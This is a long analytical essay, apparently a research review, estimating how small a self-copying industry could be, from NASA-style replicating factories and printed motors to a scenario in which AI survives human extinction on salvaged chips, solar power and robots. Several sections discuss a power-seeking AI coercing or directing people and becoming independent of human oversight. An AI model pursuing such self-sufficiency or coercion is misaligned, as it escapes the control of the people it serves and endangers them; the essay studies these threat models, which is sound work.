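In the next stage of the plan, the Autofacs would build a steel mill that uses hydrogen to extract iron from ordinary rock. A steel mill cannot shrink much, because a small batch of molten steel loses heat too quickly. Feynman guesses that the smallest practical batch is a cubic meter, enough for 100 Autofacs. At five batches a day, with each Autofac needing a new load of steel once a month, one mill could supply 15,000 Autofacs, which would weigh 750 tons in total. The mill could run below capacity, so 750 tons isn't a minimum, but adding this one material takes the design far beyond 50 kilograms.

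Everything other than steel would still come from outside, in a "starter pack" that Feynman puts at about a kilogram, though by the post's own percentages, lubricant and the other supplies make up nearly 5 kilograms of each 60-kilogram package. In the post's scenario, there are a billion Autofacs on Baffin Island, in the Canadian Arctic, after three years. They would have used a billion starter packs, or at least a million tons of electronics and other supplies. Supplying the vitamin parts would therefore take a large industry, even if the amount in each machine seems negligible.

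There is a good case for starting with something larger. Feynman prefers a small machine because it copies itself faster, so the quickest plan is to multiply first and build big machines at the end. That works for cutting steel, but cameras and control circuits are no easier to make in a smaller shop, and furnaces become less efficient. Relying on steel also lowers productivity, since hardened steel tools are easier to supply than tungsten carbide ones but wear out faster. A full-size version of the same shop would weigh about 6 tons and fill 125 cubic meters. It would take longer to copy itself, but it would have room for some of the processes that the Autofac does not include.

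### Robots that live on desert soil

The physicists Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt included mining, smelting and power from the beginning. In 1995 they published a design for a colony of robots that would spread across a desert, using only dirt, air and sunlight. They called the robots auxons, from the Greek for "to grow". *Robot, Build Thyself*, an article by Bass in Discover magazine, describes how the colony would work. Some auxons scrape up an inch of soil and others carry it to electric ovens, which separate it into metals and silicon. More auxons shape these materials into machine parts and solar panels, and the last group puts everything together. The colony has no central computer. Each robot does one job and responds to what happens nearby, so the colony can easily keep working if it loses a few.

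The design avoids mines by treating ordinary dirt as ore. Dirt contains about 5% iron, compared with 30% in a good mine, but a colony with plenty of solar power can afford to process more of it. The main difficulty is that the metals are bound to oxygen. Lackner and Wendt worked out a cycle that removes the oxygen without consuming anything scarce:

1. Hot silicon takes the oxygen from iron, magnesium, sodium and potassium, and turns into quartz.
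2. Carbon takes the oxygen from the quartz, which gives back the silicon and produces carbon monoxide. Carbon also frees the aluminum.
3. Hydrogen reacts with the carbon monoxide, which gives back the carbon and produces water.
4. Electricity splits the water, which gives back the hydrogen.

The cycle needs an initial supply of silicon and carbon, then regenerates the chemicals it uses. Industry has used most of these reactions, and the Reynolds Metals Company built a pilot plant for making aluminum with carbon. The plant worked but cost too much to run.

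Freitas and Merkle credit the design with a limited kind of closure, since the ten elements it extracts include all those in its process chemicals. They also note that the ovens reach 2,300 °C and that hot hydrogen leaks easily and can explode in air. Other studies have preferred processes like the acid treatment in the NASA design, which works at lower temperatures and leaves fewer impurities. A bigger problem is that Lackner and Wendt did not specify what the auxons, the furnaces or the chip-making plant would be made of, so nobody can check whether ten elements are enough. The two physicists looked for a reason why the idea was impossible and did not find one, but they did not draw up blueprints. They estimated that development would cost between $1 billion and $100 billion.

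The size of the smallest colony is just as uncertain. In a comparison of self-copying machines, Freitas and Merkle list the auxons at about 20 kilograms and NASA's factory at 100 tons. But a single auxon cannot copy itself, so the factory should be compared with a whole colony. Bass describes a colony that starts at the size of a football field. With one robot for every 10 square meters, it would have about 500 robots with a total weight of about 10 tons, not counting the solar panels, the ovens and the ceramic tracks the robots run on.

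Lackner and Wendt expected the colony to double every three to six months. According to Bass, it would double every six months and could cover the continent in ten years, but these figures are inconsistent. Ten years would allow twenty doublings, enough to expand a colony from a football field to about 5,600 square kilometers, roughly the area of Delaware. Covering North America would take 16 years at that rate, or 8 if the colony doubled every three months.

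### What machines have copied so far

None of these designs has been built. Freitas and Merkle describe the NASA team's plan for developing a self-copying factory, and its stages are a convenient scale for judging the machines that people have built. In the first stage, a computer with robot arms assembles another computer and more arms from large finished units, such as circuit boards and arm joints. In the second, it starts from individual chips, motors, bearings and gears. In the third, it builds the machines that make those parts.

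The simplest physical replicators do not reach the first stage. In the 1950s the geneticist Lionel Penrose and his son Roger, the physicist, built sets of plywood blocks that Sipper cites as an early case of self-replication in hardware. When a linked pair of blocks was shaken among loose ones, the loose blocks linked up in the same way. The Penroses had already cut every block to shape, so the blocks copied only the way the pair was linked.

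Between 2001 and 2003, Gregory Chirikjian, the graduate student Jackrit Suthakorn and their undergraduates at Johns Hopkins University came closer. They built LEGO-based robots that moved around and assembled copies of themselves, apparently the first mobile machines to do so, according to Freitas and Merkle. The group defined self-replication as assembling a working robot from "passive components". This definition doesn't limit how complicated the components can be, so they can contain finished motors and electronics. The Engineer, a trade magazine, reported on another set of robots, built from ready-made cubes, that could replace their own defective modules. It suggested that robots on Mars could carry spare cubes for repairs, though the robots could not make new cubes.

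Robots have also made robots on an industrial scale, in a $38 million plant that the Japanese company Fanuc opened in January 1981. Freitas and Merkle report that it ran with nobody present for one or two of its three daily shifts. But Fanuc still planned on 100 supervisory staff, rising to 200 as annual output grew from $70 million to $300 million. That was less than a tenth of the usual workforce, but the plant could draw on the rest of Japanese industry for supplies.

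The RepRap, an open-source 3D printer, by contrast makes parts but needs a person to assemble them. It lays down melted plastic in layers and can print its own plastic parts this way. Ellery, in *Are Self-Replicating Machines Feasible?* (2016), lists what must come from elsewhere: the metal rods that stiffen the frame, the joining materials, the motors, the sensors, and the computer and other electronics. The plastic parts are the simplest in the machine, so the percentage of its parts that a RepRap can print would exaggerate how close it is to closure.

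Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Ottawa, would fill these gaps by using fewer kinds of materials, parts and manufacturing processes. This makes the parts list more likely to stop growing, but the machines perform worse. For example, Ellery would make computers from vacuum tubes and rules out modern chips, because a chip factory costs about $10 billion and uses some 30 different processes.

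The program's main test is the electric motor. Ellery points out that robot arms, vehicles, pumps, drills, lathes and 3D printers are all arrangements of motors with sensors and control circuits. A printer that could make a complete motor system, including the circuits and sensors, could therefore make almost any machine. Ellery has not tried to work out a factory's size from this. The 2016 paper uses a 1-ton seed to illustrate launch costs, and *Self-Replicating Machines are the only means through which to spread through the Solar System* (Ellery, 2021) uses 10 tons.

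The motor was difficult to make. Ellery first tried driving it with wires of a nickel-titanium alloy that contracts when heated. A printed plastic version had too much friction, and a metal one turned only about once a second because the wires had to cool between strokes. Ellery then switched to conventional motors, and at one point expected to have a fully working printed one within a few months, as Live Science's *Self-Replicating 3D Printers Could Build Moon Bases, Fight Global Warming* reported.

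*Experiments in 3D Printing Electric Motors* (2025), from Ellery's group, describes the finished motor. The group printed the frame, shaft, bearings and bolts in plastic, and the core of the rotor in plastic filled with iron particles. Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee printed the magnets from a rare-earth alloy mixed with nylon. The coils were the hardest part to make. Plastic filled with copper conducted so poorly that it developed hot spots at 3.4 volts, and the 12 volts the motor needed would have melted it. The group instead cut ribbons from copper foil with a programmable cutting machine and wound them by hand. Narrower ribbons broke, so the group used ribbons 5 millimeters wide, with only 17 turns on each pole.

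The motor ran at about 700 revolutions a minute, with so little torque that the group considered it useless for practical work. The group made a version of a commercial motor with printed magnets and a printed core but ordinary wire, to see how much of this was due to the coils. It reached 54% of the commercial motor's speed. The printed magnetic parts are therefore usable, and the coils are the main obstacle. The group suggests drawing wire through dies, a conventional process that a self-copying factory would also have to include.

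This motor fits Ellery's own program badly. It took three printing methods and careful assembly by hand, and its magnets contain neodymium, which Ellery had ruled out in 2016 because lunar soil has too little of it. The group also built a motor without permanent magnets that was strong enough to close a hinged panel, but it used ordinary copper wire and a steel shaft. For printers to make their own motors, a printed motor would also have to drive a printer well enough to make the next one. The group has worked on raw materials too, and Carleton University lists a 2024 paper on a reactor that extracts aluminum from lunar soil.

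A few months later, in *3D Printed Control and Actuation for Distributed Manufacturing and Self-Replication*, Minnick, LaRocco and colleagues (2025) did more with a single desktop printer. Using solder paste for the wiring, they made a motor, a solenoid (a coil that pulls on an iron core) and a plastic strip that stores instructions. The solenoid performed as well as a conventional one. The motor, which used conventional magnets, had only 17% of the torque of a comparable commercial motor, largely because its coils had 42 turns instead of more than 200.

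The plastic strip works like the paper roll in a player piano. As it moves through a reader, openings in the strip let switches close, and the switches set the motor's direction and speed. It needs no chips, and in tests it completed 44 of 47 control sequences without help. But it holds only about 1,640 bits per gram, so a one-megabyte program would take almost 5 kilograms of plastic.

Minnick and colleagues also report that printed motors made a small gear while following instructions from a printed memory, and they call this the first 3D printing done entirely with printed control and actuation. Their own data contradict "entirely", because the gear's instructions were stored in a different kind of memory, a track of raised bumps, which cannot be decoded without a microprocessor according to their comparison of memory types.

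Even a printer that could copy all of its own parts would need something like the NASA factory's chemical plant to make its plastic and solder paste.

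## Rebuilding from what humans leave behind

The designs described so far start from raw materials or from supplies that people send. On an Earth that people had left, robots could instead take finished parts from houses, cars and data centers. Some people think this would let an AI survive with almost no industry of its own at first.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes describes the smallest version in the discussion under his LessWrong post *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He supposes, for simplicity, that everyone dies at the same moment and leaves behind an AI as capable as von Neumann, running on one chip powered by a solar panel and controlling two robots remotely. The robots can start another copy of the AI whenever they find another chip and panel, and they can build more robots from salvaged parts. Byrnes grants that the AIs would take a long time to get a semiconductor supply chain running,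 but expects them to succeed and then survive indefinitely.

*Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (Byrnes, 2023) describes an earlier version with only one robot. That robot builds a crude second one from old car parts or whatever else it can find, the two build two more, and the four become eight. Byrnes has since agreed that one robot alone wouldn't get much done.

### Why salvage changes the problem

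An abandoned city is a fair approximation of von Neumann's sea of parts. A car contains motors, bearings, wiring, a battery and several computers, which include most of the vitamin parts that the smaller designs have to import. Robots that can find such parts and fit them together can start without closure if they are good at assembly and repair, the easiest of the stages that the NASA team described.

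With salvage, the AI therefore needs to reach closure by a deadline rather than have it from the start. A commenter on the AI Impacts post about supply chains complained that it left out obvious partial fixes because it didn't approach the problem from the viewpoint of an AI trying to solve it. Salvage is one such fix. In another forum thread, a participant objected that people pictured the AI starting with nothing on a desert island, when it would inherit a whole planet's equipment.

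The AIs could need new chips sooner than the size of the stock suggests. If their number doubled every month, starting from one, and each needed its own chip, they would fill 100 million chips in a little over two years. After that, their number could rise only if better software fitted more of them onto the same hardware. Some participants expect software gains to put off the need for new chips until the AIs are advanced enough to make them easily. Those gains would help with growth, but they wouldn't keep existing chips from failing.

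Two robots and a solar panel are thus only a starting point. An AI relying on salvage would count as self-sufficient, in Cotra and Lee's sense, only if it eventually replaced the salvage with its own production.

### Two robots or a few dozen

Two robots can repair each other, but if both break down at once, neither can repair the other. How soon this happens depends heavily on how reliable they are. Suppose breakdowns are random and a working robot needs a week on average to fix a broken one. If each robot breaks down once a year, both will be out of action after about 27 years on average. If each breaks down once a month, the average falls to less than four months. A third robot would roughly double that to eight months, so an AI with unreliable robots would need to build more quickly.

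A participant in another thread proposed a larger minimum of a few dozen "human-level" robots, a factory to make more of them, a data center and a power plant. This is a guess with no calculation behind it, but a group of that size could survive many simultaneous breakdowns. With the factory, the robots also wouldn't need to build others out of scrap.

The same person thought an AI that controlled any 10,000 robots then in existence would find it hard to survive for more than a few years and eventually make new chips. This is consistent with the lower figure if "human-level" means a robot that can do whatever a skilled worker can, since most robots then could do only a narrow range of tasks. Another participant asked why so many robots would break beyond repair within a few years when the AI could use some to mend the others.

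The two proposals differ little in the number of robots, because two robots become 32 after four doublings. The data center and the power plant are a bigger difference, and whether the AI needs them depends mainly on how many chips it needs to run.

### How many chips an AI needs

This is the assumption Byrnes has worked out in most detail. Byrnes gives a 75% chance that one gaming computer with an Nvidia RTX 4090, a top graphics card at the start of 2023, could run an AI that thinks at human speed and does science as well as von Neumann. The estimate applies about three years after people learn how to build such an AI, leaving time to make the software efficient. The first versions might need far more hardware.

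The argument takes the human brain as an upper limit on the computation the AI would need. The brain has about 10^14 synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Byrnes estimates that they carry 10^13 to 10^14 signals a second in total and counts one arithmetic operation per signal. The AI would then need at most 10^14 operations a second, close to the 8.3 × 10^13 that the card can perform.

Byrnes guessed that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes of information, which the card could read through 100 times a second. In 2024 Byrnes raised the limit to 100 gigabytes after a reader brought up people with extraordinary memories, such as Kim Peek, who reportedly knew at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes kept the same odds, but the card has 24 gigabytes of memory, so at the new limit the AI would need five cards just to store that much information.

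Critics think the true number is much higher because graphics cards are poorly suited to imitating a brain. A brain stores information in the same synapses that do the computing, while a card has to fetch each number from memory before using it. One commenter calculated that a model with 10^14 synapses would have to fetch 10^14 bytes a second. The card can fetch only 10^12, so the model would need 100 of them. Another allowed one byte for each of 68 trillion connections, which would fill the memory of about 850 data-center chips. Byrnes replies that the brain uses many synapses to store each bit of information, so an AI could hold the same knowledge in far less space.

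Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a median estimate of 3 × 10^17 operations a second, or about 3,600 of the gaming cards. Their question used a less demanding definition of human-level AI, and Byrnes suspects that some of them were picturing a very large version of today's models. Byrnes also says the salvage story "basically falls apart" if each robot needs 10,000 high-end chips to control it.

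Byrnes thinks the robots could find hundreds of millions of chips in data centers. The table shows how many AIs 100 million chips could support under each estimate.

| Basis of the estimate | Chips per AI | AIs on 100 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's main estimate | 1 | 100 million |
| Speed of fetching from memory | 100 | 1 million |
| One byte for every connection | about 850 | about 118,000 |
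| Metaculus median | about 3,600 | about 28,000 |
| Byrnes's breaking point | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Even the last row leaves enough chips for 10,000 robots, so a worldwide shortage would not make the story implausible. The difficulty is getting started. Ten thousand gaming cards at full load draw about 4.5 megawatts, close to the larger minimum from the other thread, so the AI would need a working data center and a power plant before it could move its first robot.

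The number of chips needed per robot is unsettled, but it could also be lower than the number per AI. Byrnes suggests that one AI might steer several robots if simpler software handled routine movements and passed only difficult decisions to the AI. A commenter thought a self-driving car's computer would be roughly enough to run a robot.

### Power after the grid fails

A critic in the discussion with Byrnes predicted that the robots and chips would stop working within weeks or months without modern industry to support them. When asked what would break, the critic said the electrical grid would collapse within days and the AI would have no power after two weeks at most. The critic linked only to two Reddit comments, one from a forum about surviving zombies, which is weak evidence.

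Byrnes had put a solar panel in the story to avoid this problem. He acknowledges that some home solar systems shut down when the grid does, but a resourceful electrical engineer could get around that with car batteries, wires and the electronics already attached to the panels. The critic had not realized that the AI would have power without the grid, and agreed that in that case it could rebuild supply chains from scratch, though slowly and painfully.

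The reply works only for an AI that needs few chips. An RTX 4090 at full load draws about 450 watts, slightly more than a typical household solar panel delivers in full sun. A panel in a sunny place averages perhaps a fifth of its peak output over day and night, so one card running constantly would need about six panels, plus batteries. A street of houses with solar roofs could supply several cards. An AI that needed 10,000 cards would require a solar farm with more than 20 megawatts of peak output, or a power station that robots could keep running.

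Power stations might not fail as quickly as the critic expected. In the other thread, a participant argued that hydroelectric and nuclear plants can run for weeks or months without staff, and that AIs could operate part of the grid or shut it down in an orderly way. An orderly shutdown would leave more equipment in good condition, even if the plants never restarted. The person who had proposed the larger minimum had first expected the power to fail within days or weeks, but accepted that it might last for months.

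### Building robots from scrap

The robots would have to do skilled repair work almost immediately. Byrnes notes that students have built fingerless, remotely controlled robots for $20,000 that can vacuum, make coffee and cook a meal. This suggests that a capable operator can do useful work with crude hardware, but it is weaker evidence about repair, which often involves small connectors, stuck bolts and parts the robot cannot see. A commenter who had worked on data-center reliability at Google reported that it was very hard to get a robot to unplug and reseat optical cables reliably. The commenter thought a sufficiently advanced AI could solve such problems, but a robot that could not reseat a cable would be of little use for salvaging a data center.

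Building a new robot is harder than repairing one. A participant in an earlier exchange suspected that each robot made from scrap would be less reliable and less precise than the one that built it, and that the work would wear out the original. Suppose each robot takes a month to build another, and every copy is 5% worse than its builder. Two robots would become about 8,200 after a year, but the average robot would be only 74% as good as the originals, and the worst would be 54% as good. The AI could limit the loss to 5% by letting only the original two build new robots, but it would have just 26 after a year.

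Salvage would partly prevent robots from getting worse with each generation. The motors, bearings and chips in every new robot would come from human factories, so they would be as good in the tenth generation as in the first, apart from aging in storage. Only the assembly and any homemade parts could get worse, and the AI could test each robot and redo bad work. It could also collect finished robots before building new ones, and one participant noted that a single factory might contain a thousand.

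Byrnes adds that competent engineers can make impressive mechanical hands from widely available parts. But those engineers already have good hands, workshops and suppliers. No experiment has tested the claim that crude robots could do the same. The LEGO robots at Johns Hopkins built copies of themselves only from parts that people had made to fit. A first test would not need a human-level AI, because a person could steer two robots around a scrapyard to see whether they could build a third.

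### From salvage to new chips

The AI would also need to know how to repair the machines it found and build more like them. Byrnes says little about designs and manuals, and relies on the AI's ability to work out what it does not already know, which Byrnes regards as the main advantage that people had over the AI of 2023. An AI trained on much of what people have written would also start with a great deal of engineering knowledge, and it could use salvaged machines as patterns, much like the sample parts in the NASA factory.

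Robots could copy a gearbox more easily than a chip. They could take the gearbox apart, measure the gears and cut new ones. The finished layers of a chip reveal much less about the temperatures, chemicals and machine settings that produced them. Some of that information might survive on company computers, which the robots would have to power up and unlock, but engineers never wrote down all of it.

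Byrnes argues that an AI could eventually build its own supply chain, because today's is a poor guide to how complicated one has to be. People organize production to make goods cheaply in huge quantities. An AI that cared more about simplicity could accept slow and wasteful methods, such as drawing circuits with electron beams. Byrnes expects solar panels to be easier to make than chips, because there are many kinds of solar cell and at least one is probably simple to make.

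This is a good reason not to treat today's supply chain as the minimum, but it does not show that the minimum is small. In Byrnes's example, matching the output of a modern chip plant would take millions of electron-beam machines in warehouses covering square kilometers. A small population of AIs could manage with far fewer, but it would still need materials, vacuum equipment and the tools to make the machines. Nobody in these discussions lists the parts of such an industry or estimates its size. Byrnes also suggests growing brain-like computers in vats, on the grounds that brains exist, but does not describe how robots would do it.

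Before conceding the point about solar power, the critic guessed that AIs in this position would need at least 300 to 3,000 years before they could keep producing robots, because they would have little computing power and people have already used up the most accessible resources. Byrnes answers that the AI has "all the time in the world", since solar panels last for 30 years and graphics chips reportedly last for decades, especially if the robots keep them cool and free of dust.

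Decades may not be enough time to rebuild. If half of the stored chips failed every 30 years, a tenth would still work after a century. After 300 years, about 100,000 out of 100 million would still work, enough to run a sizable population of AIs if each needed only one chip. After 3,000 years, none would work. The critic's range therefore includes both success and failure, and neither side has worked out how long the rebuilding would take.

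## The case that most of a modern economy is needed

An AI running on salvaged chips would eventually need new ones. The only industry that has made advanced chips spans much of the world and employs millions of people. This is the simplest reason to expect a self-supplying robot industry to be large, and anyone who proposes a smaller one would have to show which parts of the existing industry it could do without.

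### A supply chain nobody has run alone

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, compared losing a conflict with a powerful AI to everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. AI Impacts replied in a post about supply chains that an AI that still depended on people would lose too in that case. Each step in making advanced chips relies on only a few key organizations, whose expertise others have struggled to copy.

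Globaia's online atlas of the physical supply chain behind AI maps 109 stages from raw materials to AI services, 213 dependencies between them, and 394 sites. At 32 of the stages, a single company, country or site controls most of the world's supply. An AI that lost one of these suppliers would have little chance of finding another source.

Relying on untested skills across a long chain of stages is risky even for a very good AI. If the AI had a 99% chance of getting each of the 109 stages to work without people, and the stages succeeded or failed independently, its chance of getting all of them to work would be 0.99¹⁰⁹, or about one in three. At 99.9% per stage, the chance would be about 90%. The real odds would be better, because the AI could retry a failed stage for as long as its spares lasted.

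AI Impacts considers several ways around the problem. Robots with hands as good as a person's would help, but they would also need skills that take practice, which is why most people cannot make chips. The AI might instead persuade or coerce the experts into cooperating until it had learned their jobs, but this would be harder with a large group spread around the world than with a few people it had picked. Humans might even ask an AI to prove that it could rebuild itself, for example by designing self-copying space probes, though AI Impacts thinks such a request would be obviously dangerous.

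The argument is about timing more than size. An AI that had already run every stage while people were alive would meet its requirement, whether the stages filled a continent or a single building. A commenter on the post accepted that a power-seeking AI would need people for more than zero days, and thought the interesting question was how many, which the post does not try to estimate.

*Dreams of Autarky*, by the economist Robin Hanson (1999), argues that futurists habitually expect too much self-sufficiency, and gives self-copying factories, space colonies and human-level AI as examples. Hanson argues that production is so spread out because specialists who work near one another get better at their specialty, and the gain is so large that it pays to ship parts around the world. In the past, small isolated regions grew more slowly than large connected ones. Small self-contained factories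 may keep improving, but factories that trade will improve too and stay ahead.

Hanson concedes that self-sufficiency is physically possible and asks only whether anyone would choose it. An AI that had outlived its human suppliers would have no choice. For such an AI, the essay is a reason to expect a small closed industry to be poor and slow, but not to think it impossible. Hanson's predictions about the examples have also had mixed results. Space colonies have not arrived, but large language models have come much closer to broad, human-like software than Hanson expected.

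### How many people AI needs today

In a 2026 debate with Lee in the magazine Asterisk, Cotra guesses that the current AI population needs tens of millions of people to sustain it. Lee agrees, and gives the same figure for an imagined society in which an AI makes every important decision and people only carry out its instructions. Neither calculated the figure, and Lee says elsewhere in the debate that it could be millions or hundreds of millions.

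Cotra wants researchers to track how many people AI still needs as the number falls from a million to 100,000, 10,000 or 1,000, because it matters well before it reaches zero. Once it is in the thousands or hundreds, an AI could get by with a small group of coerced or willing people. Her most extreme case is a thousand people without special training who wear cameras and earpieces and do what the AI tells them. They would work alongside millions of robots and do the tasks that had not been automated, much as people in a highly automated factory still pick things up and put them down.

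Lee thinks an AI could direct a society of people through earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them. But he does not think a thousand people would be enough, because the tasks left to humans are in too many places. Somebody has to climb a telephone pole to replace a cable, or squeeze through a crawl space to connect one. If the AI needs a resource from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine to do the 1% of the work that the machines cannot.

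Suppose AI needs 20 million workers and robots take over 99% of every job. The remaining work would fill only 200,000 full-time jobs. But a miner who is needed for five minutes a shift cannot spend the rest of it working in a Taiwanese chip plant, so the number of people required depends on the number of sites. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes about 4.2 people working 40 hours a week. That comes to about 1,700 people for the 394 sites in Globaia's atlas, and about 420,000 for 100,000 mines, substations, depots and factories.

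Cotra's estimate of thousands and Lee's estimate of millions could therefore both be right, for industries with different numbers of sites. Lee's examples come from an economy that serves people. An AI without human customers could abandon most telephone poles and many mines, and move production closer together. But Globaia's sites are only the critical ones, and each depends on its own suppliers.

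Robots that replaced the last workers would have to be everywhere those workers had been. Lee points out that if a thousand robots were enough, the AI could use ones that broke down every week and keep fixing them. Millions of robots scattered across the world would have to be cheap, durable and easy to repair, and Lee doubts that such robots are close.

### How fast the number could fall

The two disagree far more about the future. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI will probably arrive within ten years, and wrote in January 2026 that it might arrive within five. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20%.

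Lee's forecast comes from years of reporting on robots. About six years before the debate, he visited George Mason University to see Starship's sidewalk robots, which delivered lunch at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but the robots are still not everywhere, even though they needed no major breakthrough. Lee suspects that repairs, human support and thin profit margins held them back. Once there is a working prototype of a robot with all the relevant human abilities, he expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million or a billion affordable machines. He does not think that prototype exists yet.

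He also doubts that companies will want to automate the last few percent of the work. A specialized machine bolted to the floor is usually cheaper and tougher than a humanoid robot. A company can have the machine do 95 to 99% of the job and hire a person to bring it parts or fix it. On this view, production could expand enormously and still need people.

This is a good argument about a profitable company, but it applies less well to an AI that wanted to survive on its own. Such an AI might automate the last 1% at a loss if it controlled enough money or machinery and the robots could physically do the work.

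Cotra thinks robots are limited more by their control software than by their bodies. She expects broad training to produce robots that can do many physical jobs, just as language models learned to code, converse and write essays at around the same time. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, raised the problem that companies have a strong reason to automate a chip plant but perhaps little reason to automate an obscure supplier several steps upstream. General robots would address this problem because nobody would have to develop a separate machine for each trade.

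Cotra also expects the chip shortage to provide a strong push. AI companies already want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can supply, so anything that helps build more plants would be very profitable. Lee agrees that new plants would be profitable, but is unsure whether a shortage of routine labor is delaying them. He thinks engineers' unwritten expertise may be harder to supply.

The sidewalk robots are weak evidence against Cotra on this point, because delivering lunch earns far less than making AI chips. They are better evidence about the rest of the supply chain, where margins are often thin. Lee and Cotra each named observations that would change their minds. Lee would move toward her view if humanoid robots quickly became numerous, cheap and easy to repair, even with clumsy hands. Cotra would expect a longer wait if robots of any kind failed to take over more steps in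 making chips and power.

Both forecasts mostly assume that AI would automate something like the present economy. Neither Cotra nor Lee tried to work out how much smaller an industry designed to sustain AI could be. If it could be much smaller, AI might become self-sufficient before robots could do every job people do now. Cotra does allow for one shortcut, in which a superintelligent AI develops microscopic self-copying machines and bypasses ordinary industry. Lee thinks enough smart AIs would probably find some way, but that a new kind of technology might take decades to develop.

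### Asking language models how long it would take

*The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (2024), by Hiroshi Yamakawa of the University of Tokyo, takes a different approach and gives an even longer estimate. It lists 21 technologies that AI would need to maintain itself, including self-repair, spare parts, energy supply, resource acquisition and self-replication. It concludes that AI would probably need more than 100 years to become independent without human help.

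The figure comes from language models. Yamakawa drew up the list in conversation with ChatGPT, then had versions of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini rate each technology from 1 to 5. A rating of 1 meant a few months to several years of work, 3 meant a few decades, and 5 meant possibly more than a century. The models rated each technology under four conditions: people helping on site, people helping remotely, AIs alone on Earth, and AIs alone in space.

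In four of the five runs, the ratings rose steadily as human help decreased. The AIs would need several decades with full support, and just under a century for many of the technologies with remote support. For AIs alone on Earth, two runs gave a century or more for many items, while the other two gave several decades to a century for everything except self-replication and ethics. The main estimate of more than a century is therefore better supported for space than for Earth.

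The fifth run, the second with Gemini, reversed the order. Gemini rated the technologies as hardest with human help and easiest for AIs alone in space, where most received a 2.5, which would mean a few decades at most. Yamakawa then looked for reasons this might be true, such as plentiful sunlight and freedom from regulation. But Gemini's two runs gave opposite answers to the same questions, so it is hard to put much weight on either.

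The list has problems too. Three of its 21 items concern ethics, including the ability to follow the norms of human society, which the models rated as extremely hard to acquire without people. An AI could keep its power plants running without that ability. The models also learned from much the same text, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Yamakawa warns against trusting the predictions too much, but argues that human forecasts on such questions often have no clear logic behind them either.

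All five runs placed self-replication among the hardest items, which is the result most relevant to the size of an industry. The paper gives chip factories as an example of the large facilities that self-replication would require, but it does not estimate how many.

### The smallest population that could keep modern technology

People who write about space colonies have asked a similar question about humans. In 2010 the science-fiction writer Charles Stross asked how many people it takes to maintain, but not necessarily advance, the current level of technology. His lower limit was 100 million, according to the extract in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*. Civil aviation alone might need half a million specialists. Even a field that needs only 500 experts has to train about 20 new ones a year, along with future trainers and some people who will drop out. Training enough people therefore requires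 a large education system.

Stross also argues that everyday machines have become much harder to maintain. In the early 19th century, the crew of a sailing ship could repair every significant part of it with the tools and skills on board, which nobody could do with an airliner. Even a space suit takes hundreds of people, if not thousands, to design and build.

Stross's upper limit is a billion, roughly the combined population of North America, the European Union, Japan, Taiwan and China's industrial zones. Marginal Revolution's *How many people are needed to maintain current living standards?* (2010) guessed that a world with only that many people, mostly from rich countries, would be about 15% poorer per person than the actual one. Poor countries supply raw materials and buy exports, and with fewer customers each industry would spread its fixed costs over fewer sales.

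In *A billion people would be plenty to sustain civilisation* (2025), the economist John Quiggin, writing as John Q, checks that figure against history. In the second half of the 20th century, the rich countries of the OECD made nearly everything a modern economy required, apart from some raw materials, and their combined population did not reach a billion until 1980. A second estimate starts with 400 million people in the United States, which somewhat overstates the country's population. It adds 100 million who make America's imports and another 100 million who supply those workers, for a total of 600 million. Both figures are upper limits on the population needed, because a smaller one might also have been enough.

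Estimates below that vary widely. A commenter on the same post thought 500,000 to a million people could manage with the right automation and small-scale production. In a 2010 discussion, someone guessed fewer than a thousand, by analogy with the engineering and mathematics departments of a small university. Someone else in that thread thought a decent car industry alone needed tens of millions of people, and probably hundreds of millions. The guesses differ by a factor of about a million, and nobody supported theirs with a list of jobs.

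That thread followed a post by the political scientist Henry Farrell, *The Tasmania Effect* (2010), about another reason small populations might lose technology. The post draws on research into the people of Tasmania, who had the simplest set of tools on record when Europeans arrived. They had lost some of their ancestors' tools and had not developed many that people used in Australia, 150 kilometers to the north. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich explained this with a model in which learners copy their teachers imperfectly. A large group makes up for the losses because a few people are unusually skilled and others imitate them, but in a small group such people are too rare, and skills decay. Farrell finds the idea plausible but notes that it seems to rest more on modeling than on evidence.

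Both this argument and Stross's point about training depend on how humans learn. An AI that has learned a skill can copy it exactly, so it would not need 20 trainees a year to keep 500 experts, or a large population to guard against forgetting. It also wouldn't need airlines or medical schools. According to one of Farrell's commenters, it takes about two million people to support one medical school. Stross's 100 million also includes children and retired people. Slightly fewer than half of Americans have a payroll job outside farming, and at that rate 100 million people would include about 45 million workers.

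The point about complexity still holds, because copying skills perfectly does not reduce the number of skills an airliner or a chip plant requires, or the number of machines needed to use those skills.

### A rough count of the jobs

Official employment figures give a better idea of the scale than guesses about whole civilizations. The table uses preliminary figures for October 2026 from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. The first group covers the industries an AI would most obviously need, and the second covers some of the industries that build for or supply them.

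| Industry | US employees (thousands) |
|---|---|
| Semiconductors and other electronic components | 377 |
| Utilities | 612 |
| Mining, including oil and gas | 566 |
| Primary metals | 374 |
| Fabricated metal products | 1,469 |
| Chemicals | 907 |
| Machinery | 1,104 |
| Truck, rail and water transportation | 1,691 |
| **First group** | **about 7,100** |
| Nonresidential and heavy construction | 5,114 |
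| Vehicles, aircraft and ships | 1,770 |
| Telecommunications, data centers and web hosting | 1,014 |
| Plastics and rubber | 695 |
| Other computers and electronics | 632 |
| Electrical equipment | 448 |
| Glass, cement and similar products | 421 |
| Oil refining and pipelines | 167 |
| **Both groups** | **about 17,400** |

The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts 159.3 million nonfarm employees in the United States. The first group makes up about 4.5% of them, and the two groups together about 11%. The rest work in places such as hospitals, schools, shops and restaurants. The claim that "most of a modern economy" is needed is therefore too strong if it means most jobs. It is more defensible if it means heavy industry, since the two groups include most of manufacturing and nearly all of mining.

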